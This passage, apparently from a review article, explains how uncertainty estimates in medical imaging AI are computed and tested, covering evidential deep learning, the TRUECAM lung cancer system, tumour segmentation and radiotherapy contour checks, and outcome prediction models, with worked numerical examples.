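probability of class k = aₖ / S

uncertainty = K / S

The values of a also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. Under this distribution, a class probability with mean p has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p) / (S + 1)].

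| Evidence for cancer, benign | S | Probability of cancer | Uncertainty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 49, 49 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 98, 0 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Evidence of (1, 1) and (49, 49) gives the same probability, but the uncertainty, K/S, is 0.5 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The network has little evidence for either class in the first case and a lot for both in the second, as might happen with a tile that experts would also disagree about. As with disagreement between networks, a rule that refers only cases with high K/S would accept such a tile, so a hospital would have to check the probability as well.

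Training uses labelled images, as usual, with the loss

Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)]

where yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a cancer tile, evidence of (1, 1) gives a loss of 0.60 and (49, 49) gives 0.505, so this loss can reward a network for claiming more evidence without improving its prediction. Sensoy and colleagues added a penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes, which increases over the first rounds of training. In one of their tests they rotated an image of a handwritten 1. An ordinary network called it a 2 or a 5 with high probability at some angles, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees.

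### Does the evidence measure what the network lacks?

A label tells the network which class is correct, but not how much evidence the image contains. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, examined what the network learns in its place. For several closely related losses, they proved that with unlimited data the best solution is

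aₖ = 1 + v × (true probability of class k)

where v depends on a penalty setting that the developer chooses. Suppose a tile is cancer half the time. With v = 2, the network learns evidence of (1, 1) and an uncertainty of 0.5. With v = 98, it learns (49, 49) and an uncertainty of 0.02. The images and labels are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the setting. Sensoy and colleagues' loss also leads to a fixed target, although it has no simple formula. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data, accuracy rose but the supposed epistemic uncertainty hardly changed.

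A network can also stop learning from the images it most needs to learn from. According to *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), this happens once the evidence for every class is zero. An image of a rare tumour could stay at zero evidence however often the network is trained on it.

One reply is that the score can be useful without being an exact measurement. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method to study clicks on search results, but treats it as a heuristic and adds a penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a single point. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, describe the resulting uncertainty as relative rather than absolute. A relative score would be enough for referral, which only requires ranking cases in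 the right order, but a clinician could not read an uncertainty of 0.02 as a 2% risk.

Shen and colleagues accept that the methods can detect unfamiliar inputs, since S can be large for images like the training data and small for others. To measure epistemic uncertainty, they propose training several networks on different samples of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce their disagreement. This method was close to the best in their tests of detecting errors and unfamiliar images. The extra computing happens during training and the finished model needs only one pass per tile, so it suits a hospital better than an ensemble does.

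### Single-pass methods on photographs

A recent benchmark gives both methods weak support. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on everyday photographs, and the table shows some of the results for photographs in 1,000 classes. The first column gives accuracy averaged over every share of cases the model might answer, taking the most certain cases first. The others give the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images. DDU, another distance-based method, measures how densely training images surround a new image in feature space.

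| Method | Average accuracy | AUROC, similar subjects | AUROC, very different subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Spectral-normalised Gaussian process | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

Neither the spectral-normalised Gaussian process nor evidential learning matched the plain network on any measure. The networks in this test started from weights pretrained without spectral normalisation, which may have put the Gaussian process at a disadvantage. But both methods also scored below the plain network on a smaller, ten-class set of photographs, where training started from scratch. DDU beat the plain network on all three measures on that smaller set, so distance could still be a useful signal.

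### TRUECAM: three steps in lung cancer

Results were better in lung pathology. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* describes TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma, the same task as in Dolezal and colleagues' dropout study. TRUECAM combines a spectral-normalised Gaussian process with conformal prediction sets and removes ambiguous tiles.

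The researchers, mainly from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Vanderbilt University, used 941 slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), one per patient. They trained on 65% of the patients and used another 15% to choose the best version of the network. They used 100 of the remaining patients for calibration and the other 89 for testing. They repeated the split and the training 20 times. They also used 1,306 slides from 416 patients in another American collection, CPTAC, as outside data.

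Tile removal addresses a labeling problem. Every tile inherits its slide's diagnosis, so a tile of normal lung may carry the label "adenocarcinoma". After training the distance-aware network, the researchers sorted the training tiles into three groups by their features. One group came mostly from adenocarcinoma slides, another came mostly from squamous slides, and the third had no clear majority. The researchers discarded this mixed group, which held 66.7% of the tiles, and trained a new network on the rest. For a new patient, the software ignores any tile that falls into the mixed group.

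Removing the same number of tiles at random reduced accuracy, so the choice of tiles mattered. A pathologist who had not seen the model's output marked the areas useful for diagnosis on two slides. These areas largely matched the less ambiguous tiles, while the ambiguous ones showed inflamed lung, supporting tissue or dead tissue. Two slides are too few to show how often the filter discards tumour.

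The main result is a 72.0% cut in errors at a target coverage of 95%. The table breaks this down for the 89 test patients. The two middle rows are estimates from the reported accuracies.

| Version | Patients with a single answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 89 | 14 |
| Distance-aware network | 89 | About 11 |
| With ambiguous tiles removed | 89 | About 9 |
| With prediction sets as well | About 74 | Fewer than 4 |

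About half of the reduction therefore came from a more accurate classifier, and the other half from referring about 15 patients to a pathologist. Referring 15 patients at random would have removed only one or two of the nine remaining errors, so the referrals were well chosen. About 5% of the 74 patients who got a single answer still got a wrong one.

At 99% coverage, errors fell by 93.8%, but most patients needed a pathologist. Before tile removal, the distance-aware network with prediction sets gave about six more correct single answers than dropout, an increase of 23.4%, which implies about 32 correct single answers for 89 patients. Tile removal did not raise that number at 99% coverage. On CPTAC, the same calculation gives about 66 correct single answers for 316 patients, compared with 36 for dropout.

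The distance-aware network was 4.9% more accurate than dropout on CPTAC and 7.2% more accurate than the plain network. But the researchers ran dropout only five times per tile and built its prediction sets from the average probability. They made referrals without using the spread between passes, which Dolezal and colleagues used to filter tiles and refer patients. The results therefore favour the distance-aware network's probabilities but do not show that it beats the full dropout method.

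The distance-aware network processed tiles almost as fast as the plain one and five times as fast as dropout. The researchers also say that removing tiles cut computation by 66%. However, the software has to extract a tile's features before it can assign the tile to a group, so the saving seems to apply only to later steps.

The distance-aware network's prediction sets met the coverage targets on CPTAC after the researchers calibrated them on 100 labelled CPTAC patients. The plain and dropout networks also met the targets, but fewer of their prediction sets held a single answer.

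The researchers also added TRUECAM to foundation models, large networks trained on many kinds of pathology images. These models were more accurate to begin with, and the gains were smaller. Without prediction sets, TRUECAM reduced the error rate by 10.0% for UNI and 8.5% for CONCH. A third model, TITAN, was wrong in fewer than 5% of cases on one test set before any referral, and the 95% target then produced empty prediction sets. For a model this accurate, a hospital should choose a stricter target, or the procedure will withhold answers that are mostly right.

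TRUECAM also narrowed some differences between patient groups, although it wasn't trained to do so. Compared with the plain network, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-performing racial groups shrank by 38.1% on TCGA and 78.3% on CPTAC. At 90% coverage, the gap between men and women in average prediction set size shrank by 51.6% on TCGA and 73.0% on CPTAC. The racial comparison on TCGA is fragile because one of its three groups (White, "others" and "not reported") was small. A typical evaluation set of 189 patients would include only about 20 "others", so one patient could change that group's accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

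The work has since appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. In an August statement, PolyU (2026) reports that TRUECAM also works for subtypes of breast, brain and kidney cancer and for sorting slides into 46 classes. This addresses a limitation of the earlier lung study, which tested only two classes.

### Rejecting slides from outside the model's scope

TRUECAM checks whether a slide is out of scope before classifying it. The researchers tested this check on 631 patients with bladder, adrenal, eye or uterine tumours, none of them adenocarcinoma or squamous cell carcinoma. About two thirds were bladder cancers, chosen partly because aggressive ones can closely resemble lung cancer. The researchers compared the uncertainty from the Gaussian process with a simpler score, equal to 1 minus the average of the tiles' highest class probabilities.

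With Inception-v3, the image network used in the main experiments, the simpler score detected out-of-scope patients better than the Gaussian process's uncertainty did. The simpler score's AUROC was 0.949 with the complete distance-aware method, 0.884 with dropout and 0.876 with the plain network. With the foundation models, the Gaussian process's uncertainty was better, at 0.967 against 0.882 for UNI and 0.984 against 0.750 for CONCH. The researchers suggest that foundation models have richer features, which make distances more meaningful. Inception-v3 also lacks the shortcut connections that keep different images apart, so feature collapse may have weakened its distance-based uncertainty.

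These AUROCs still allow many false alarms. At one threshold, the Inception-v3 system caught 92.9% of out-of-scope patients, and 95% of the patients it rejected were out of scope. With 631 out-of-scope patients and 189 lung patients, this implies about 31 wrongly rejected lung patients, or 16%. A threshold that caught 99% of out-of-scope patients also rejected 39% of the lung patients. In a hospital where 10 of 1,000 submitted slides were out of scope, that threshold would send about 386 lung slides to a pathologist to catch those 10.

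Missing such slides undermines conformal prediction, because no set of lung diagnoses can contain the right answer for a bladder tumour. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of lung and out-of-scope patients without any check, coverage fell to 47.8%, about half the 95% target. TRUECAM therefore combines the check with conformal risk control, which it uses to loosen the cut-off until average coverage reaches the target on a mixed calibration set. If 3% of the accepted patients are out of scope, coverage among the lung patients must rise to about 98% for the average to reach 95%. More patients then get both labels and go to a pathologist, possibly including some with bladder tumours that the check missed. But the cut-off depends on the share and kind of out-of-scope slides in the calibration set, and a hospital may not know in advance what share or kind it will receive.

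The same check can reject lung cancers that look unfamiliar. When the researchers used it to exclude some of the CPTAC slides, accuracy on the remaining slides improved. These patients had cancers that the model was meant to classify, so the rejections reflected domain shift rather than a wrong kind of tumour. Knowing which of these causes is more likely would help a pathologist who receives a rejected slide, but a single score does not show which one applies.

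### Is a squamous cancer from another organ out of scope?

Dolezal and colleagues tested their lung model on 3,156 slides of squamous cancers and adenocarcinomas from other organs, and counted correct, confident answers as a success. The TRUECAM paper treats non-lung cancers as inputs that a lung model should reject. By that standard, the model fails if it confidently labels a colon slide "adenocarcinoma", even though the cell type is right.

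The disagreement depends on what the model's answer means. If the answer names only the cell type, success on other organs shows that the model has learned something general about how these cells look. If the answer means "lung adenocarcinoma", a correct cell type can still mislead, because a tumour in the lung may have spread from the colon, and the patient may then need treatment for colon cancer. A hospital that uses the model to choose lung-cancer treatment therefore has good reason to reject such slides, or to confirm where the tumour began before using the answer.

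The two groups' definitions of success conflict more than their experiments do. TRUECAM's out-of-scope set excluded adenocarcinomas and squamous cancers, and both groups wanted the model to withhold an answer on tumours of other types. The TRUECAM experiments do not show whether its check would reject a colon adenocarcinoma. Running the check on Dolezal and colleagues' 3,156 slides would show this, but a developer would first have to decide whether a high rejection rate is good or bad.

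## Uncertainty in tumour outlines and radiotherapy contours

A classifier gives one answer per image or tile, whereas a segmentation model labels every voxel, about 9 million in a typical brain scan. Dropout, ensembles, evidential learning and conformal prediction all work on single voxels, so a developer can easily produce an uncertainty map, which colours each voxel by its uncertainty. It is harder to turn the map into something a hospital can act on, such as a decision to check one patient's outline or a range for a tumour's volume.

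### Borders and whole lesions

Researchers usually judge an outline by its Dice score:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of voxels in the model's outline, |B| is the number in the expert's, and |A ∩ B| is the number in both. If the model marks 900 voxels, the expert marks 1,000, and 855 are in both outlines, the Dice score is (2 × 855)/(900 + 1,000), or 0.90.

The score depends heavily on tumour size. The table shows the score for cube-shaped tumours when the model's outline is one voxel too small on every side.

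| Width of tumour | Share of its voxels on the border | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 voxels | 10% | 0.95 |
| 20 voxels | 27% | 0.84 |
| 6 voxels | 70% | 0.46 |

Uncertainty maps show high uncertainty along every border, even when the outline is good. A border voxel often contains both tumour and healthy tissue, and the model's probability falls from nearly 1 inside the tumour to nearly 0 outside it, passing through 0.5, where entropy is highest. Experts also disagree most about these voxels. Korreman and Ren (2025), in *Understanding and leveraging uncertainties in autosegmentation for radiotherapy*, point out that uncertainty within the range of expert disagreement can be clinically acceptable. The map may still display this uncertainty, giving the clinician more to look at.

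The location of the uncertainty can therefore matter more than the amount. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (Biswas, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained five nnU-Net models to outline cancer on whole-body scans. PET shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and CT shows the anatomy. The 1,611 scans came from people with melanoma, lymphoma, lung cancer, prostate cancer or no visible cancer. The models differed only in their random settings, but the volume of cancer they missed varied by 60% between the best and the worst.

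In the study's example images, uncertainty formed a rim around lesions that the ensemble had outlined correctly, but filled the whole region when the ensemble had missed a cancer or marked healthy tissue as cancer. Across the validation scans, disagreement within the ensemble was highest in false alarms, lower in missed cancer and lowest in correctly labelled voxels, so it detected false alarms better than missed cancer.

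Even that result may overstate how well model disagreement reveals missed lesions, because Biswas and colleagues calculated the AUROC for detecting errors using only voxels inside the model's outline or the expert's. This excludes healthy tissue where the models disagree but correctly mark nothing, which a radiologist looking for missed lesions would also have to check.

The researchers then trained new models with the disagreement map as an extra input. The map seemed to help the models find missed cancer, as the missed volume fell by 32% on 321 test scans. But the volume of healthy tissue wrongly marked as cancer more than doubled, and the Dice score barely changed (0.620 before, 0.617 after).

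### One score for the whole scan

The simplest way to summarise an uncertainty map is to average it over the scan, but this can hide a missed lesion almost completely. Suppose a brain scan of 8.9 million voxels, each 1 mm wide, shows a main tumour 40 mm across and a second tumour, 5 mm across, that the model missed. The main tumour's border contains about 5,000 voxels with an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits each, which adds up to 2,500 bits. The missed tumour has about 65 voxels, so it adds at most 65 bits. The scan's average is 0.00028 bits per voxel without the missed tumour and 0.00029 with it, and a slightly blurrier border on the main tumour would have the same effect. Ranking patients by this average would mostly rank them by the surface area of their tumours.

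Averaging over a region around the tumour avoids diluting the score with millions of background voxels. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* uses all voxels in the model's or the expert's outline, plus a margin of two voxels. A hospital has no expert outline for a new patient, so it could draw the region only around the model's outline, which would exclude a tumour the model missed elsewhere in the brain. Another option, based on the PET/CT images, is to look for connected patches of high uncertainty that are not part of a border. A developer would have to test how many of these patches are healthy tissue.

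The same study tested whether uncertainty responds to poor image quality. It used 1,351 labelled cases from BraTS-GoAT, a competition in outlining different kinds of brain tumour on MRI. The researchers trained three networks from different random starts on 1,080 cases and tested them on the other 271. They then degraded the test scans with noise, blur, uneven brightness or altered contrast and ran the networks again.

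On clean scans, the single network's confidence was already a fair guide to its errors, with an AUROC of about 0.87 for detecting wrongly labelled voxels. The ensemble raised this by less than 0.01. The difference was larger on degraded scans. With the most uneven brightness, the single network's Dice score fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its expected calibration error rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its average uncertainty rose by only about 5%. Disagreement within the ensemble rose by 23% on the same scans, and by 31% on scans with the strongest blur.

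Part of this contrast comes from the units. The study measured disagreement as a variance, and a 23% rise in variance is only an 11% rise in standard deviation, though that is still about twice the single network's response. These are also averages over 271 scans, so they do not show whether one degraded scan would stand out from the normal variation between patients. Disagreement did not become better at locating mistakes, as the AUROC for detecting wrong voxels fell from about 0.87 to 0.86. A rise in disagreement could therefore warn a hospital about a scanner or a scan, but the clinician would still have to find the errors.

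The researchers also entered a five-network ensemble in the competition, which scored it on 450 new cases. The ensemble typically failed by missing small tumours separate from the main one. It missed between 1.6 and 2.5 lesions per case, depending on the part of the tumour being outlined, and marked between 0.3 and 1.1 that did not exist. The researchers could not check from the competition's results whether an uncertainty score would have flagged these cases.

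### A range for the volume of a brain tumour

Doctors monitor many meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain, with repeated MRI scans. When the measured volume rises slightly, they need to know whether the tumour has grown or the measurement has varied. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that gives a range for the volume. The method uses five evidential networks, each of which outputs a distribution of tumour probabilities for every voxel.

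The software draws 1,000 probabilities per voxel from the five distributions and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. It then calculates low, main and high estimates of the tumour's volume. The low estimate includes only voxels whose remaining probabilities are all above 0.5. The main estimate includes voxels whose average probability is above 0.5, and the high estimate includes voxels with any remaining probability of 0.5 or more. The table shows an invented tumour with voxels of 1 mm³.

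| Part of the scan | Voxels | Average probability | Range | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 8,000 | 0.97 | 0.92–0.99 | Low, main and high |
| Inner edge | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.35–0.90 | Main and high |
| Outer edge | 1,200 | 0.35 | 0.10–0.65 | High only |
| Healthy tissue | All others | 0.02 | 0–0.05 | None |

The estimated volume is 9.0 cm³, with a range of 8.0 to 10.2 cm³. Guennoun and colleagues call this a 95% range, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that it contains the true volume 95% of the time. The low volume comes from counting every doubtful voxel as healthy, and the high volume from counting them all as tumour. The range would be too wide if errors in different voxels were independent, because they would largely cancel out, and it could be too narrow if all five networks made the same mistake. It therefore has to be tested against volumes from expert outlines.

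The researchers developed the networks on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They tested them on 68 scans from 43 other UCSF patients and on scans of 353 patients from Duke University. One ensemble contained five networks of the same design, and another mixed three designs. The table shows how often the range contained the expert's volume.

| Method | UCSF | Duke | Median Dice score at Duke |
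|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential ensemble, mixed designs | 93% | 72.8% | 0.93 |
| Evidential ensemble, one design | 87% | 60.6% | 0.92 |
| Monte Carlo dropout (two dropout rates) | 66–72% | 17.6–20.7% | 0.92 |

The mixed ensemble's median Dice score was 0.93 at both hospitals, so the overlap did not show that the ranges had become unreliable at Duke. There, the range missed the expert's volume in 96 patients, while a true 95% range would have missed it in about 18. The Duke images had the skull digitally removed, unlike the UCSF test images, which may explain part of the drop in reliability.

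Dropout's ranges were much too narrow, but their widths were slightly better than the mixed ensemble's for ranking scans by volume error. On the UCSF scans, the correlation between width and relative volume error was 0.74 for dropout and 0.63 for the mixed ensemble. Dropout could therefore help a hospital choose which scans to check, but a doctor could not rely on its ranges to judge whether a tumour had grown.

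The test also excluded tumours smaller than 0.3 cm³, which removed 25 of the original 93 UCSF scans. Guennoun and colleagues argue that precise volumes are not clinically meaningful at this size. They used four patients to illustrate how the ranges can be used over time. In one, the tumour shrank after radiotherapy to a volume outside the earlier range. Comparing two ranges is only a rough test of change. If the networks wrongly label the same vein as tumour on both scans, each range may be wide as a result, but the error largely cancels out when the doctor compares the volumes.

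### Prostate volume after removing uncertain pixels

Prostate volume affects decisions about biopsy because doctors use it to calculate PSA density, which is the blood level of the protein PSA divided by the volume. A higher density suggests a higher risk of cancer, so overestimating the volume can make cancer look less likely. For example, with a PSA of 8.8 ng/mL, a volume of 59.4 mL gives a density of 0.148, and 65.5 mL gives 0.134.

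*Impact of uncertainty quantification through conformal prediction on volume assessment* tested a way to correct prostate volume estimates on MRI scans of 377 patients. Five networks outlined the prostate, and class-wise conformal prediction with a target coverage of 85% gave each pixel a prediction set of possible labels. The researchers removed every pixel whose set did not contain exactly one label. They then compared the resulting volumes with radiologists' estimates, which were calculated from the prostate's three dimensions by treating it as an ellipsoid.

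| | All pixels | Uncertain pixels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average volume (radiologists: 59.4 mL) | 65.5 mL | 60.7 mL |
| Average difference from radiologists | 6.07 mL | 1.27 mL |
| Range expected to hold 95% of differences | −14.3 to 26.4 mL | −13.6 to 16.2 mL |
| Dice score | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The average improved because the networks had drawn the prostate too large, and removing uncertain pixels tends to shrink the outline. If the networks had drawn it too small, removing those pixels would probably have made the estimate worse. When the researchers chose stricter error rates, which leave more pixels uncertain, the method underestimated the volume. Differences for individual patients remained large.

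The higher Dice score measures overlap after the researchers had set aside the hardest pixels, so it does not mean that the method drew a better outline. A classifier's accuracy rises in much the same way when difficult cases are referred. In practice, a clinician would have to decide how to label the pixels that were set aside. The calibration set contained millions of pixels but only 41 patients. Errors within one scan tend to occur together, so the set provides much less independent evidence than the number of pixels suggests.

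### What a wrong contour does to the dose

In radiotherapy, outlines are usually called contours, and they determine where the radiation goes. Planning software looks for beams that give the prescribed dose to the target while limiting the dose to nearby organs. If the target's contour is too small, part of the tumour may receive too little radiation and grow back. If it is too large, or if an organ's contour is in the wrong place, healthy tissue may receive a harmful dose.

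A contour that is 2 mm too small all around a spherical tumour 40 mm across leaves out 27% of the tumour's volume. The margin that planners add for movement and positioning errors may cover the missing part, but then less margin is left for those errors. A contour error also repeats at every session that uses the same plan, whereas positioning errors vary from day to day.

Hospitals already use software to draw many of these contours. In *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction*, Borden, Graham‐Knight and colleagues (2026) note that acceptance tests for this software rely mainly on measures of overlap and distance, with little assessment of uncertainty. They applied conformal prediction to lung and heart contours on CT scans from breast-cancer patients to show where in the image a model is uncertain.

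### Checking contours while the patient waits

Errors are harder to catch in online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff take a new scan at each session and adjust the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ConQuE, a system that checks the contours. It takes one MRI slice with one contour and classifies the contour as acceptable or in need of revision, so nobody has to interpret a voxel map.

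The data were contours of the prostate and six nearby structures from 311 prostate-cancer patients, 31 of whom the researchers kept for testing. Clinicians had approved the acceptable contours, and the researchers made faulty ones by enlarging, shrinking, shifting or roughening them by up to about 6 mm. ConQuE runs each slice 30 times with dropout, which takes about 13 milliseconds, and uses the entropy of the average probability as its uncertainty score.

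ConQuE classified 93.9% of the test contours correctly and caught 96.9% of the faulty ones (its recall). Both accuracy and recall fell as uncertainty rose, so the uncertainty score was useful for deciding which contours a clinician should check. Yan and colleagues used validation data to set an uncertainty threshold for each structure and sent contours that exceeded it for review. The table shows two thresholds for the prostate.

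| Target recall for the prostate | Contours sent for review | Recall on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 3.2% | 98.6% |
| 100% | 33.9% | 100% |

Avoiding the last few misses therefore required about ten times as many reviews. Clinicians would also have to correct any contour that ConQuE confidently marked as faulty, and the 33.9% doesn't include that work.

Half of the test contours were faulty by design, and 86% of the alarms for the prostate were correct. If only one contour in ten were faulty and ConQuE otherwise performed the same, about 60% of its alarms would be false. The same procedure generated the faults in the training and test sets. Real contouring software may fail in other ways, for example by continuing the prostate into slices where it has already ended. Yan and colleagues plan to train on contours that clinicians have labelled and to test the system during actual treatment.

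### A probability map for the breast

Some targets have no visible edge. After breast cancer surgery, for example, the clinical target volume includes tissue that may contain microscopic disease, which CT cannot show. In *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation*, Riani, Ubeira-Gabellini and colleagues (2026) trained six models on contours from 861 patients and tested them on 100 patients treated later at the same hospital. They combined the four best models into a map showing how many of them included each voxel.

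Each of the four models had an average Dice score of 0.91 or 0.92 against the clinicians' contours, similar to the agreement between clinicians. But the region that at least one model included was on average 123 cm³ larger than the region that all four included. The models differed most at the outer side of the breast and at its upper and lower ends.

The map probably understates the uncertainty at the upper and lower ends of the target. One of the models needs a box around the target to draw a contour, and Riani and colleagues took this box from the clinician's contour. To make the comparison fair, they cropped the other models' contours to the same top and bottom. Without cropping, the upper end of those contours typically differed from the clinician's by 0.6 to 1.35 cm, depending on the model.

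The percentages on the map have also not been tested as probabilities. A voxel is labelled 50% when two of the four models include it, but the study did not check whether half of clinicians would include it or whether such voxels contain cancer half the time. All the models learned from the same clinicians' contours, so they can all reproduce a habit that clinicians at another hospital would question. For now, the map is best suited to showing clinicians which areas to review.

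### Time, dose and outcome

None of these studies calculated how the uncertain voxels would change the radiation dose or tested whether using uncertainty improved patients' outcomes. Riani and colleagues leave the dose analysis to future work. A useful start would be to plan each breast treatment twice, once on the region that all four models include and once on the region that at least one includes, and compare the doses to the breast, heart and lungs. If the doses hardly differ, much of the 123 cm³ may not need a clinician's attention.

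*Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025), by Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, did measure working time. Four oncologists corrected automatic contours of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients, then corrected the same contours again at least four weeks later with a map showing where ten cross-validation networks disagreed. Three oncologists recorded their times, and their median time per patient fell by 0.7, 1 and 2 minutes, or 14% to 33%. The fourth estimated seven minutes in each round.

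The oncologists always used the map in the second round, so practice or memory of the cases could explain some or all of the time saved. One of the three faster oncologists did not find the map helpful. In areas of low uncertainty, the oncologists changed half as many voxels as before. Rogowski and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the model, but the study had no independent correct contour to check whether the omitted changes were needed. A trial that randomised the order and calculated the dose from the final contours could show whether saving time made the patient's treatment worse.

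## Uncertainty in predictions of survival, recurrence and side effects

Clinicians must wait two years to check a prediction of two-year survival, whereas they can check a tumour outline on the day the software draws it. After two years, some patients have left follow-up, and treatment, sometimes chosen because of the prediction, has changed the outcomes of the others. Even a perfect model could not predict every outcome correctly, because patients with identical scans and records can fare differently.

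### Why a 50% risk can be correct

Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% risk of recurrence, and a model predicts exactly that risk for each of them. About 50 of the cancers return. The predicted risk was correct for every patient, and the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, but a researcher who turns the predictions into yes-or-no answers will count about 50 errors. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that two patients with the same values for every predictor can have different outcomes, and that this does not invalidate the prediction.

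A predicted 50% risk of recurrence is unreliable if the cancer returns in 80% of the patients who receive that prediction, or if an equally good model would have predicted 15% for the same patient. Barreñada and colleagues measured how often models disagree in this second way by training 59,400 of them to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applying them all to the same 100 patients. These models were diagnostic, but predicting future outcomes involves the same modelling choices.

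When the models differed only in their random sample of 10,000 training patients, the range containing 95% of a patient's estimates averaged 4 percentage points. It grew to 39 points when the models also differed in type, in how they handled measurements and in which hospital supplied the data. The average AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.92 to 0.93 throughout. An ensemble that uses one network design and one hospital's data leaves out most of this variation.

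The usual test of an uncertainty score, which checks whether accuracy rises when the most uncertain predictions are removed, can also make a correct prediction of 50% risk look like a bad one. Suppose a model predicts the true risk exactly for 200 patients, half with a risk of 10% and half with a risk of 50%. If it answers "no" for everyone, it is right for 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, or 70% overall. Entropy is highest at 50%, so removing the more uncertain half raises accuracy to 90%, even though the predicted risk was correct for every patient removed.

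The spread between networks has a milder form of the same problem. At a predicted risk p, a small spread in the logits becomes a spread in probability roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is nearly three times as large at a risk of 50% as at 10%. A better test, which the perfect model would pass, groups patients by uncertainty score and checks whether the predicted risks match the observed rates in each group.

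### Side effects and tumour control in head and neck cancer

Radiotherapy has two main kinds of outcome model. Tumour control models predict whether treatment will keep the cancer from returning, or how long the patient will survive. Normal-tissue complication models predict side effects from radiation to healthy organs. Some simple complication models are already in clinical use, according to the review *Uncertainties in outcome modelling in radiation oncology* (Dünger, Mäusel and colleagues, 2025).

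In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores for networks predicting side effects and tumour control at a hospital in Groningen. The side-effect data came from 1,205 patients with head and neck cancer, including 241 kept for testing. The tumour-control data came from 340 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the middle part of the throat, including 85 kept for testing. All the networks used CT scans and clinical data. Those predicting side effects also used the planned radiation dose, and those predicting tumour control also used PET scans.

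The researchers ran each network 50 times with dropout, trained ensembles of ten networks, and made 50 altered copies of each patient's data for test-time augmentation. The table shows the AUROC for predicting each outcome.

| Outcome | Share of patients | Plain network | Dropout | Ensemble | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing at six months | 22% | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
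| Moderate to severe dry mouth at six months | 42% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Death within two years | 24% | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Return or persistence of cancer in the head or neck within two years | 25% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The only statistically significant drop was for augmentation on swallowing. Rotating a scan or adding noise to it is a plausible change. Adding noise to a dose plan is less realistic, and altering a patient's age or smoking history this way makes no sense.

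For each method, MacRae and colleagues calculated the entropy of the average prediction, the variance of the predictions, and mutual information. Predictions with lower uncertainty were more accurate in almost every combination of model, method and score, and ensembles showed the closest match between certainty and accuracy. Lower uncertainty did not go with higher accuracy for augmentation on the side-effect models when the score was variance or mutual information, or for dropout on dry mouth when the score was mutual information. Mutual information is the difference between two entropies, so random variation between runs can obscure it when they are nearly equal.

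With dropout or an ensemble, removing the most uncertain half of the patients raised accuracy in predicting swallowing problems from about 80% to over 90%. However, 78% of the patients had no swallowing problem, so answering "no" for everyone would have been almost as accurate as the model was on the full group. The researchers counted errors at a threshold of 0.5, so some of the removed patients may have had intermediate risks that the model estimated correctly. Thresholds based on Youden's index gave a similar trend, but this method still scores each predicted risk as a yes-or-no answer.

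Good ranking did not bring better-calibrated probabilities. In predicting dry mouth, the calibration error was 0.18 for both dropout and the ensemble, 0.15 for the plain network and 0.08 for augmentation, although the statistical uncertainty ranges overlapped. Calibration matters here because clinicians use the predicted risk of complications to guide treatment.

Training on more patients rarely reduced the uncertainty scores. Entropy stayed level or rose slightly, and only the ensemble's variance and mutual information for dry mouth predictions fell. MacRae and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty was much larger than epistemic uncertainty, and that networks trained on few patients underestimated the aleatoric part.

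The study provides little evidence about patients unlike the training group. All the patients came from one hospital, and the side-effect test group was a random sample of them. The results were similar for cancers of the larynx and the pharynx, but the training data contained many of both. This limitation is common in the field. *Emerging applications of artificial intelligence for risk stratification*, a review of AI models for head and neck cancer, found that few had been externally validated and that systematic calibration analyses were missing.

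### Intervals for drug response

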